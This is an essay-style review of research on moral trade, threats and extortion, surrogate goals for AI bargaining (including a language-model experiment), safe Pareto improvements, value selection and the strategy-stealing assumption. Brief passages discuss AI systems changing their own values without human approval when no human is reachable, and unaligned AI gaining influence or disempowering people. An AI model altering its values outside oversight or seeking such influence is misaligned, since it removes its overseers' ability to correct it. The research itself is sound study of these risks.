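The majority already has the 100 galaxies it wants, so it would lose nothing by giving up the others, but it still needs a reason to sell them. The minority might offer stars close to home or goods that arrive sooner, and the price could be very low if many owners were competing to sell galaxies they had no use for. Forethought compares this to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. But he couldn't buy coins from museums or from owners with a sentimental attachment to them, and some people might be just as attached to an untouched sky. A majority might also forbid the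 minority from using the galaxies it bought as it wished.

If the correct view is satiable, the minority that holds it may not need to trade. A group that would be satisfied with one galaxy in 1,000 has ten times what it needs if it owns 1% of them. The main danger for such a group is that others will use their share to do things it considers terrible.

### When both sides want everything

Now suppose that both views are linear and have nothing in common, so that each side considers the other's favourite use of a galaxy worthless. The two sides' shares of the maximum then always add up to 100%, because every galaxy that changes hands adds as much value for one side as it removes for the other. If the majority has 99%, a deal that raised the minority from 1% to 2% would leave the majority with 98%, so the majority would refuse it. A market would not help either, since the majority values each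 galaxy as highly as the minority does and has 99 times as much to spend.

Forethought regards this as a serious possibility, because very rich people may spend most of their money on whatever they never get enough of. Someone who already had every comfort she wanted might keep collecting galaxies or building shrines to herself. Such people need not be altruists, and they would have little use for anything a minority could offer.

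Even groups with linear views can trade if they need different resources. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines one group that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another that wants to fill it with happy simulated minds. The first needs the iron and carbon in planets and the second needs energy from stars, so they could trade.

Suppose, for example, that the majority gets 90% of its value from iron and 10% from energy, that the minority gets 10% from iron and 90% from energy, and that the majority owns 99% of both. The minority hands over its 1% of the iron, which is worth 0.9% of the majority's maximum value. In return, the majority can give up 9% of the energy, which is also worth 0.9% of its maximum, and still achieve 99% of that maximum. The minority now has 10% of the energy and no iron, so it achieves 9% of its maximum instead of 1%.

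### Hybrid goods

The two sides might also find one use of resources that they both value. Forethought calls this a hybrid good, and calls two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if one group cares only about bliss and another mostly about wisdom, they could build a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

Suppose that both views are linear and that resources spent on a hybrid good achieve 70% of the maximum for each side. The majority will accept any deal that leaves it with at least 99%. If the two sides spend *h*% of all resources on the hybrid good and the rest on whatever the majority likes best, the majority achieves (100 − *h*) + 0.7*h*, or 100 − 0.3*h*. This equals 99 when *h* is 3.33. The minority then gets 0.7 × 3.33, or about 2.3%. This is more than double its original share, but still very far from a near-best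 future.

The result depends heavily on how good the hybrid is. If each side values the hybrid at a fraction *q* of the maximum, the minority's final percentage is *q*/(1 − *q*), for *q* up to 0.99.

| Value of the hybrid good to each side | Share of all resources spent on it | Minority's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 1% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 95% | 20% | 19% |
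| 99% | 100% | 99% |

A minority gains nothing from trading for a hybrid good that each side values half as much as its favourite. To achieve half of the maximum value on its own view, the minority needs a hybrid that each side values about 98% as much as its favourite. Forethought doubts that such goods will be common among linear views, because the most efficient way to produce value on each view is probably very specific.

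The prospects are better when the majority can give the minority what it wants and lose little. Suppose that the majority fills its galaxies with digital workers and hardly cares whether they are happy. Making them happy everywhere might leave the majority with 99% of its value and raise the minority from 1% of its maximum to 70%. So how much the majority loses by producing a hybrid good matters more than how much the minority likes it.

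A real majority would probably contain many groups with different linear views, and the same hybrid would have to suit most of them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), a research note about goods that many people value for moral reasons, makes a similar point about equal partners. If two groups each own a galaxy and find a hybrid that both consider almost perfect, each gets only about twice the value it had alone. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred equal groups would all have to consider the same hybrid nearly ideal.

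### Dividing the gains

When a deal can benefit both sides, there are usually many ways to divide the gains. With the hybrid good worth 70%, the minority would accept anything above 1%, and the majority would let it have anything below 2.3%. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that gives the largest number when the two sides' gains are multiplied together. Each side's gain is measured from its fallback point, which is what it would get if the talks failed.

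In this example the majority gains 1 − 0.3*h* points and the minority gains 0.7*h* − 1. The product of these gains is largest when *h* is about 2.4, which gives the majority 99.3% and the minority 1.7%. Each side gets half of the most it could have gained from the trade.

The LessWrong post *Gains from trade* objects that multiplying two people's utilities makes no sense in itself. A defender of Nash's solution can answer that the product is only a way of finding the deal. Doubling the units in which one side measures its gains doubles the product for every possible deal, so the same deal still has the highest product. Other rules include the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had.

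Tomasik works through the Nash solution for a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side counts total victory as 100 and total defeat as 0. Compromise is possible because they care most about different things. The ecologists may care more about large animals and variety than about the number of insects, so the welfarists could remove much of the suffering without destroying what the ecologists value most. In Tomasik's model, if the welfarists get *w*, the ecologists can get 100 − *w*²/100. At *w* = 50, the ecologists can get 75.

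If talks fail, the two sides fight and the winner takes everything. With equal chances of victory, fighting is worth 50 to each side, and the Nash solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63. If the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, fighting is worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, and the Nash solution gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives nearly the same result here. Both sides still gain from compromise, but the welfarists get little more than half as much as before, although the range of possible compromises hasn't changed. Tomasik accepts that in bargaining "might makes right", because a side's share depends on its power and not on its numbers or the merit of its cause.

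An easily satisfied majority may also have a reason to deal, depending on the fallback point. If failed talks leave it with its 99,000 galaxies, it already has everything it wants and gains nothing from a deal. But suppose failure would start a fight for total control that the majority has a 99% chance of winning. A guarantee of its favourite 100 galaxies then raises its expected value from 99% to 100% of its maximum. The Nash solution gives it exactly those 100 and the minority everything else, so the majority is insured against losing the fight and the minority gives up little.

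Some people would rather fight than split resources. Tomasik imagines someone who believes that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. To her, an even chance of controlling all the matter in the universe is worth half the maximum, but half the matter for certain is worth only a quarter, so she would refuse to split it. A lottery for all the matter, like Ord's coin toss, would suit her as well as a fight with the same odds and would avoid the damage.

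### When the bargain happens

The same people can reach very different deals depending on when they bargain. Forethought explains this with people whose preferences are quasilinear, meaning that they care a great deal about basic comforts, but soon have enough of them, and care a little about further wealth, but always want more of it. Suppose members of the majority value a safe and comfortable life at 1,000 and all the distant galaxies together at 1.

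If the two sides bargain early, before anyone is secure, the majority might have a 99% chance of winning everything and a 1% chance of losing even its comfort. That gamble is worth 0.99 × 1,001, or about 991, to the majority. A guarantee of comfort with no distant galaxies is worth 1,000, so the majority should accept it. The Nash solution then gives the minority all the distant galaxies. If the two sides wait until everyone is rich and safe, the majority no longer needs the guarantee. Only the distant galaxies are left to bargain over, and because both sides value them linearly, the minority's expected share stays at 1%.

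Early bargaining therefore helps the minority only if the majority would otherwise risk lacking something it badly wants. Another reason to bargain early is that people don't yet know what they will want after reflection. Forethought suggests they may be more willing now to promise to follow some widely accepted method of reflection than once they know where it leads them.

Distance also favours an early deal. Tomasik considers a federation spanning the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives sent as signals from the edge would take 55 million years to reach a congress at the centre, and its decisions would take just as long to get back. People would also struggle to check whether distant galaxies were keeping their promises. He thinks the easiest time to divide space is before the first self-replicating probes leave. The parties could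 each take different regions, or agree on one mixture of their values and send it everywhere, so that nobody could gain by grabbing extra territory. Either plan assumes that settlers would keep the same goals for billions of years, which may be very hard to ensure.

A group whose influence is growing may do better to wait before compromising. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild animal suffering is small now but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't settle early for too little. He compares this to a start-up deciding whether to sell, and notes that Groupon turned down $5.75 billion from Google in 2010 and was worth less than that by 2012.

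A minority that bargains early also does so before most of the reflection that might show it what is valuable. If it asked for a particular kind of utopia, it might later find that it had chosen wrongly, so it would do better to ask for galaxies that it could use however it later thought best.

### Why similar views may gain least

Forethought suggests that people can bargain more easily with those whose values are very different from theirs than with those who nearly agree with them. Suppose Annie and Bob both think that worship matters more than anything, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob want the same resources for worship, and no single act can worship both gods, so neither can offer the other much. Claudia wants things that matter little to either of them, so each can probably make a better deal with her.

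The hedonistic utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best are in the same position as Annie and Bob. If each group values the other's favourite experience at a hundredth of its own, a minority with 1% of the galaxies gets about 2% of its maximum value, because the majority's galaxies are worth a little to it too. Trade adds nothing unless they can find a good hybrid experience. So reflection could leave a minority worse off by turning an environmentalist majority that was happy with the Earth into a utilitarian majority that wanted every galaxy for a slightly different kind of bliss.

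People whose values overlap can still gain a lot from trade if they all care a little about the same thing. Forethought's 2026 note gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of herself, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", a good that everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of consensium at a thousandth of a galaxy of her own simulations. If everyone acts alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each loses one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of consensium, which is worth a thousand times as much to her. Each person gains from the switch only if more than a thousand people take part, so it requires many people to share power.

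Each person would do better still if the others switched and she didn't. The note describes an initial hope that superintelligent systems could solve this free-rider problem with voluntary contracts, but concludes that the problem is surprisingly hard to escape. Someone might even alter her own mind to stop caring about the shared good, so that she no longer had a reason to contribute to it. Taxation could work, as it does for public goods today, but it requires a government with power over all the owners.

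The result also depends on people's preferences. If they always spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on each kind of good, whatever the prices, coordination will not lead them to spend more on consensium. The shared good also has to be the right one, since people could all care a little about something worthless.

### What each side must bring

Trade requires less of most people than widespread convergence does. The majority only has to want something the minority can offer and be willing to make and keep a deal. It can do this without accurate moral beliefs or any wish to do good.

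The minority has to want the good de dicto, meaning that it wants whatever is actually good. It also needs accurate beliefs about what is good, or a way of reaching them before it uses its galaxies, and it needs resources or bargaining power of its own to trade with. When everyone's views are linear in resources, the minority's initial share of resources largely determines the outcome.

Ord says that moral trade makes the world better only by the standards of the people who trade. He is still optimistic because he thinks people's moral views probably at least cluster near the truth, so changes that improve the world by those views will usually improve it in fact. This hope is reasonable for trades about meat and poverty. But if only a narrow range of futures is near-best, views that are close to the truth can still miss most of the value, and trade among people who hold such views would help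 them produce the wrong things more efficiently.

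## Threats and other ways that trade can fail

A group's gain from a deal depends on what would happen without one, so the group can get better terms by making that alternative worse for the other side. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't care about them at all. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Forethought uses this example to distinguish threats from trades. In a trade, both sides think the deal leaves the world better, or at least no worse. If Bob gives in, his resources go to things he thinks are worthless, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

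Whether an offer is a threat depends on what the person making it would have done anyway. A farmer who keeps hens in small cages because it is cheap might offer to give them more room for a fee, and Bob might gladly pay. But if the farmer bought the hens only because he expected Bob to pay, he is extorting money. Bob may not be able to tell the difference, just as Ord's moral traders cannot be sure what their partners would have done without a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a group could make this even harder by altering its own values, or binding itself by contract, so that it really would produce things others hate unless they paid it not to.

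Researchers have published little about such threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them. Forethought's researchers think the problem is important but say they have not studied it closely.

### How a few threats can cancel most of the value

Alice never has to hurt an animal if Bob always gives in, and she has no reason to threaten him if she knows he will never give in. The animals suffer when the two misjudge each other, because Alice may have committed in advance to carrying out her threat so that Bob would believe it. AI systems could make the same mistake. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes two systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. The successors cannot both get 60%, so they have to fight.

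Suppose that a civilization spends 99% of its resources on good things and 1% on carrying out threats, and that the harms weigh 100 times as much as the goods the same resources would have produced. The goods add 99 and the harms subtract 100, so the total value is slightly negative. In general, if a fraction *f* of resources goes to harms that weigh *w* times as much as goods, the total is 1 − *f*(1 + *w*) of the maximum. If *w* is 100, the future falls below half of the maximum, and so stops being near-best, once about half a percent of resources goes to harms. If *w* is 1, this happens at 25%.

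Harms could weigh this much for several reasons. Some people believe that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. Others believe that there is a limit to how good a future can be but not to how bad. Even someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally might find that a given amount of matter and energy can produce far more misery than joy. Threateners would also look for whatever their victims mind most, so they would probably choose harms that their victims consider among the worst.

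People with good values may be easier targets for threats. Forethought suggests they may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. They also care about more things that others control. A selfish collector of galaxies cares only about himself and his collection, and he can guard both, but someone who cares about suffering wherever it occurs can be threatened with suffering in any galaxy, including those that others own. This is a serious problem for a minority that hopes to reach a near-best future through trade.

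Having more groups to trade with may help less than it seems. When a reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's post discussed the benefits of spreading power widely, Moorhouse replied that expected harm might grow with the number of actors much as expected good does.

### Results by type of moral view

How much damage threats do depends on which moral view is correct. Satiable views are bounded above, meaning they limit how good a future can be, and linear views have no such limit. Bounded views also differ in how they combine goods and harms. Some subtract harms from goods and then apply the limit to the result, while others apply the limit to the goods alone and then subtract harms.

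Suppose, as before, that a civilization has 100,000 galaxies and that filling 100 of them with good things is enough to reach the limit. Suppose also that people fill 99,000 with good things and 1,000 with harms.

- If harms weigh the same as goods and one subtracts them before applying the limit, 98,000 galaxies' worth of good remains, and the future is as good as possible.
- If harms weigh 100 times as much, the same calculation gives −1,000, and the future is worse than nothing.
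- If one applies the limit to the goods alone, they count for 100 however many there are, so the extra 98,900 galaxies cannot make up for any harm. The total is then −900, or zero if there is an equal limit on how bad the harms can be.

Forethought first assumes that carried-out threats use a small but meaningful share of resources, and then considers a future without them.

| The correct moral view | Near-best future with some carried-out threats? | Without threats? |
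|---|---|---|
| Bounded above; goods and harms summed together; harms not weighted heavily | Likely | Likely |
| Bounded above; summed together; harms weighted heavily | Unlikely | Likely |
| Bounded above; summed apart; harms limited too, by at least as much as goods | No; the total is zero at most | Likely |
| Bounded above; summed apart; harms unlimited, or with a much larger limit than goods | No; the total is probably negative | Likely |
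| Unbounded above; harms not weighted heavily | Unlikely, unless the view shares good hybrid goods with others | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| Unbounded above; harms weighted heavily | Unlikely | Unlikely, with the same exception |

Trade helps bounded views most, but threats undo this benefit on every bounded view except the one in the first row. Forethought concludes that people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires large sacrifices. It also recommends giving a small share of all resources to views that are easy to satisfy, in case one of them is correct. MacAskill's estimate of the future's value, in which he calls trade a good reason for optimism, leaves out the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. He describes this as a big omission.

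### Giving threats a harmless target

One proposal accepts that people will make threats and tries to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested it in unpublished work in 2016, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017) describes someone who fears death threats and so comes to care strongly about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. A criminal can now demand her money and threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, as she might have done to save her life, but if she refuses and the criminal carries out his threat, nobody dies.

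People can hardly choose to care about a platinum sphere, but engineers might build AI systems that care about one. For such a "surrogate goal" to work, Baumann argues, it should not distract the system when nobody is threatening it, so the object should be very rare, or the system should mind it only when it results from a threat. Threatening to make the sphere should also be about as attractive to a threatener as the original threat. If it is much easier, more people will make threats, and if it is harder, they will go back to the original target.

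The threatener must also believe that the system cares about the spheres. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), Baumann points out that this conflicts with the first condition. People judge what others care about largely by their actions, and a system that spends nothing on preventing spheres will not seem to mind them. He hopes developers could make an AI system's goals visible to everyone. Also, only the threatener may know what each threat would cost her. To be confident that she will choose the sphere threat, the system has to make it somewhat more attractive than the original, which weakens the system's bargaining position.

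Yudkowsky thought surrogate goals would defeat themselves. A system that truly dislikes platinum spheres has a reason to protect itself from threats to make them, perhaps by adopting another surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the system could also care about keeping its new values, though he is not sure how to arrange this. Even if a surrogate goal worked perfectly, the system would still lose resources whenever it gave in to a threat. So a surrogate goal protects the world from the harm of carried-out threats, but it doesn't protect good people from extortion.

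*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) tested whether language models could behave as if they had a surrogate goal. It used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and one that is harmless to the target but equally bad for the threatener to carry out. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the harmless version, it threatens to burn its own money instead. The model should give in to the harmless threat exactly as often as it would to the ordinary one.

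Telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training a model on examples worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate prompts. The first asks the model whether the scenario contains a harmless threat, the second has it rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and the third asks it to respond only to the rewritten version. The researchers separated the steps partly because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less inclined to give in. The procedure also had fewer side effects than training. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the procedure changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for training.

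This shows that a language model can imitate a surrogate goal in simple cases. But the experiments used old models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse, whereas a real victim might call the police or answer the rumours. The experiments also did not test whether threateners would choose the harmless threat, and the proposal is useless if they don't.

### Keeping the bargaining and removing the fight

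Surrogate goals are one kind of "safe Pareto improvement", a change in how people bargain that leaves no one worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want a desert full of oil. Each parliament lets a commission of experts decide whether to invade or hold back, and if both invade, there is a terrible war.

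The parliaments could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to choose only whether to send the country's leader to claim the desert. The parliaments would also have the commissions treat a double claim as if it were as bad as war, perhaps by tying the commissioners' pay to the result. Each instruction would bind only if the other country gave a matching one. The commissions would face the same rewards as before, so they should make equivalent choices. A country that would have backed down still would. If both countries would have invaded, their leaders would both claim the desert instead of going to war.

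The main advantage over the Nash solution is that neither parliament has to predict what the experts will do or agree on a fair division. The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption may be false, because experts who know there can be no war might be bolder, whatever their pay.

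*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) extends the idea by letting the parties pay each other or sell bets to outsiders. Suppose two drivers race towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, they crash and each gets −9. The total is 6 unless they crash, when it is −18.

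Before the race, the drivers agree that each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Both will swerve whatever they wrote, so nobody crashes, and they will then make payments that give each driver what the written choices would have given him. If both write "dare", each must end up with −9, which leaves 24 over. They promise this 24 to whoever holds a ticket they sold beforehand. In one equilibrium of this game, each driver writes "dare" one time in six, so the ticket pays out one time in 36 and is worth two thirds. Selling it at that price raises the drivers' expected total from 5⅓ to 6.

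The scheme requires a buyer who cannot influence the drivers, and the drivers must not learn the price before they choose. It also assumes that the drivers can always pay what they owe, and that payments can make up for any loss. The last assumption is reasonable for oil, but someone who cares about animals may not accept money in place of the animals' welfare.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games for each number of options per player from three to nine. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and much larger. But a game often has several such improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Payments tended to make this disagreement harder to settle, because they also let one player gain at the other's expense.

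A party might also refuse to join. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that people may demand more once conflict is less harmful, much as insured drivers may take more risks, and that their opponents will expect this. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study computer programs that bargain for their owners and "renegotiate" when their demands clash, replacing the conflict with an outcome that is better for both. The Center reports that each party would choose to take part under certain conditions, including that the parties commit simultaneously and can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents. Researchers at the Center are still studying whether the result holds without these conditions.

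### Prohibition and majority rule

An effective ban on threats would protect both the animals and the minority's resources. But Forethought doubts that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last. Groups that expect to gain from making threats have a reason to hold out for better terms. Courts would also have to distinguish threats from trades, which Baumann thinks is quite difficult.

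A government that could stop threats everywhere could also ban whatever most people dislike. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. A hedonist could argue that these laws ban the best things money can buy. Similarly, a minority might trade for 99,900 galaxies and then be forbidden to use them for the one thing it values. In a market, the minority could pay others to accept that use. But voting gives a mild dislike the same weight as an overwhelming preference, so a majority might ban something it would have allowed for a small fee.

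One safeguard is a rule that lets each group do as it likes with its own galaxies, but that rule would also let Alice mistreat animals in hers. A constitution would have to forbid threats without forbidding unpopular goods, and the majority might find the two equally repugnant.

Majority rule can also fail when nobody wants to ban anything. One vote rarely changes a result, so a voter loses little by backing a worse future, but she is sure to gain by showing loyalty to her friends. Forethought worries that people might therefore vote to signal their allegiance. Forethought also distinguishes between procedures that give people what they want and procedures that combine their best guesses about what is right. Suppose that 1,001 people vote on a moral question, and each independently has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. But if people vote for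 what they or their friends want, the result may be little evidence of what is right.

### Early decisions

Early decisions can make a near-best future impossible before most people have worked out what it would be, which Forethought calls early lock-in. By the time people make the most important choices, they may be unable to reach that future even if they all want to.

The remedies for threats may depend on early decisions. Suppose developers fix an AI system's bargaining demands before giving it a surrogate goal. Because they know that threats will soon be harmless to them, they may demand too much, and other parties may refuse to cooperate. If the system instead gets the surrogate goal first and then sets its own demands, it has as much reason to be cautious as it would without the goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if developers introduce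 them before any other bargaining commitments.

Rules meant to keep AI systems under control could also stop them from adopting surrogate goals. Developers might forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone, no human would be left to approve a surrogate goal, however much harm it would prevent. The Center suggests an exception for when the system cannot reach any human.

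## Competition and selection: theories of which values spread

What a group can gain from trade, and how well it can resist threats, depends on how much it owns. Competition changes who owns what over long periods, and it may favour people with good values or hold them back.

### Patience and saving

People who care about future generations as much as their own have a reason to invest money that others would spend. The economist Philip Trammell applies this to charity in "Patient Philanthropy in an Impatient World", arguing that donors who discount the future less than other people can often do more good by investing first and giving later. Robin Hanson, also an economist, has argued that selection will eventually favour people and organisations that take a long view, and Christiano relied on a similar hope in his 2013 post. Forethought adds that altruists might also have more children, for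 a similar reason.

In a standard economic model, people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their spending do best to spend a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to the rate at which they discount the future. If investments return 5% a year, someone who discounts the future by 2% a year spends 2% of her wealth, which therefore grows by 3%. If she discounted it by 1%, her wealth would grow by 4%.

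Suppose a patient group owns 1% of all wealth, and its wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. The others start with 99 times as much, so the group must grow 99-fold relative to them to own half. That takes ln(99)/0.01, or about 460 years, and going from half to 99% takes another 460. A group that starts with a millionth of all wealth, Forethought's lower limit for partial convergence, needs about 1,380 years to reach half.

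These periods are short compared with the future of a civilization that survives, but the group has to keep its values throughout. If about a quarter of its wealth passes to heirs with ordinary values in each thirty-year generation, the one-point advantage disappears. A group that grows by having large families faces the same problem, since children help a cause only if they take it up.

Forethought's main objection is that patience can serve any goal. A person can want a second thousand years of pleasure for herself as much as the first, or save for centuries on behalf of a mistaken ideology. Selection for patience gives no group an advantage over equally patient rivals. Suppose that 1% of wealth belongs to patient people with accurate moral views and 4% to patient people who want other things. If the patient eventually own nearly everything, those with accurate views will own about a fifth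 of it. The remaining rivals will also always want more, and trade helps least when both sides have linear views. Finally, discounting the future may be morally correct, in which case selection for patience favours people who are mistaken.

The other objection is that 460 years may be far too long to wait, because Forethought thinks people may soon make the decisions that settle the long-run future. Patient groups might gain control sooner by buying claims to distant galaxies from people who hardly value them, but that requires a bargain as well as time.

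Savings are also useful only to someone who can protect them. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) considers an extreme case of patience.

In this paper about why nobody has seen signs of aliens, a civilization waits for the universe to cool, because computing uses less energy at lower temperatures. Meanwhile, machines guard its territory. They stop its own members from starting to compute early and younger civilizations from reducing the territory's value, for example by launching self-replicating probes. Spending resources early makes sense only when it prevents larger losses later. A patient group keeps what it saves only if it can stop its neighbours from taking it.

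Wealth might also concentrate for reasons unrelated to patience. *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (2019) argues that whoever controls the most resources can spend the most energy on reaching new ones, and so ends up with nearly everything, even under completely fair competition. But the leader's share rises only if its holdings grow by a larger percentage than its rivals' holdings, not just by a larger amount.

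### Races that burn the prize

Hanson's paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons" (1998) describes a much less hopeful kind of selection, in which colonists who turn more of each star system into probes reach the next systems sooner. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier are those who use up nearly everything they find in order to move on, leaving little behind for anyone to enjoy.

The cryptographer Wei Dai gives a small example in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, an online discussion of whether people with good values can simply copy their rivals. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each burns some amount *c* of what it owns, and the players divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Player A ends up with

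0.5 − *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub>/(*c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>).

When each player chooses its best response to the other, each burns 0.25, half of what it owns. They then split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. If they had agreed to split it without racing, each would have had 1. The race destroys a quarter of the total without giving either player a larger share. With ten players instead of two, the race burns nine tenths of the first galaxy.

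The result depends on how much a player gains by burning more than its rival. Suppose each player's share of the second galaxy is proportional to the tenth root of what it burns, so a player that burns twice as much as its rival wins only about 52%. Both players then burn a tenth as much as before, and the race destroys only 2.5% of the total.

Extra speed seems to have sharply diminishing returns. A probe travelling at 99.9% of the speed of light reaches a galaxy a million light-years away about 9,100 years before one travelling at 99%, and needs about 3.5 times as much energy per kilogram. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves only about 900 years. But even a short lead may be worth a great deal if whoever arrives first can keep the galaxy. Dai points out that racers could also send more ships instead of faster ones.

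Hanson's model does not estimate how much a race would waste. Under the model, a race could waste most of a galaxy, or only the starlight emitted while it lasts, which is a tiny fraction of the light the galaxy's stars will ever produce. Selection for wasteful colonists also requires many generations of colonists. If probes can reach every star in the galaxy in one or two hops, there will be few generations, although settlement between galaxies might still involve many.

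In other models, the winning strategy depends on the circumstances. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) compares civilizations by how fast their probes travel and how long they take to use the matter they reach. In one comparison, civilizations with faster probes end up with more if they start early, but if they start late, when space is already crowded, those that use matter sooner do better.

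*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) uses ideas from the study of disease to model a civilization as either a parasite that exhausts its host planet or a partner that looks after it. Partners do better within one planetary system, because parasites don't survive long enough to leave it. As interstellar travel gets faster, parasites do better, and they eventually dominate. The paper acknowledges that its account of how civilizations behave is assumed, but the mechanism is plausible, because a civilization that can easily leave a planet loses little by ruining it.

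### Futures that nobody chose

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom imagines a world of digital minds that can copy and alter themselves. Minds that spend time on play, love or art have fewer resources left for making copies than minds that only work. Minds might also hand over more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until no conscious being remains. Everyone involved could regret this, yet each could lose by being the first to stop. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could reliably control such evolution.

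Guive Assadi's "Will Humanity Choose Its Future?" (2023) defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He describes three conditions that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a large advantage for defenders, which would let a society safely ignore its competitors. Forethought counts this kind of future among the obstacles to a near-best future that could remain even if nearly everyone converged on the correct moral view and wanted to act on it.

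This might begin with ordinary economic incentives. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, government and culture without any sudden AI takeover. These institutions have served people partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI systems take on those roles, organisations that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that don't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The disempowerment argument also assumes that organisations can't agree on limits, but a few large states and companies might find agreement easier than the competing minds in Bostrom's scenario would.

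### When agreement helps

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mainly asks whether agreement can help. He first sets aside human labour, which he expects to be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough. Human values might still compete, because AI systems could do the work while people decide what it is for, just as someone can hire a security guard to protect her children without being any good at fighting. Carlsmith also assumes that engineers can make AI systems pursue any goal equally well, and he asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage.

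Some competition leaves every party worse off than an available alternative would. Countries in an arms race would all prefer smaller arsenals, and colonists in a race like Hanson's would all prefer to burn fewer resources. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases because nobody wants the waste, and better technology may make promises easier to keep, for example through the iron-clad contracts Forethought describes.

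He thinks a harder problem is that some values may win because their holders are willing to be ruthless or wasteful, and those people have no reason to agree to stop.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

In games such as noughts and crosses, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could "steal" it by making any opening move and then playing as if she were second. The extra move could never hurt her. Paul Christiano applied this idea to the long-run future in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumed that for any strategy an unaligned AI system could use to influence that future, a similarly sized group of humans has a comparable strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they want.

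Carlsmith's example is a utilitarian competing with an AI system that only wants paperclips. Both can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in what they finally build. If the assumption holds, a minority with good values would keep roughly its starting share of resources. That alone would not produce a near-best future, but the minority would still have something to trade.

Christiano explained in the comments that he meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established result. Carlsmith, Dai and others describe many ways in which it might fail:

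- Good people may refuse to lie, steal or kill, while their rivals do whatever works.
- The most effective strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which count as losses only for those who care about them.
- People may have to protect fragile human bodies, which gives their enemies an easy target.
- Agents who don't care what their descendants value can save the cost of keeping those values stable.
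- Some values may simply be easier to spread by persuasion.
- People who stop to reflect may launch their probes later than those who don't.
- People may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Dai thinks this is a serious problem if AI systems defer to their users' mistakes.
- Some people may care little about the distant future, or hand their resources to an AI system that seemed like a good idea at the time.

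Christiano expected people's lack of concern for the future to give unaligned systems only a one-time advantage. Dai replied that even a one-time advantage could destroy much of the universe's potential value.

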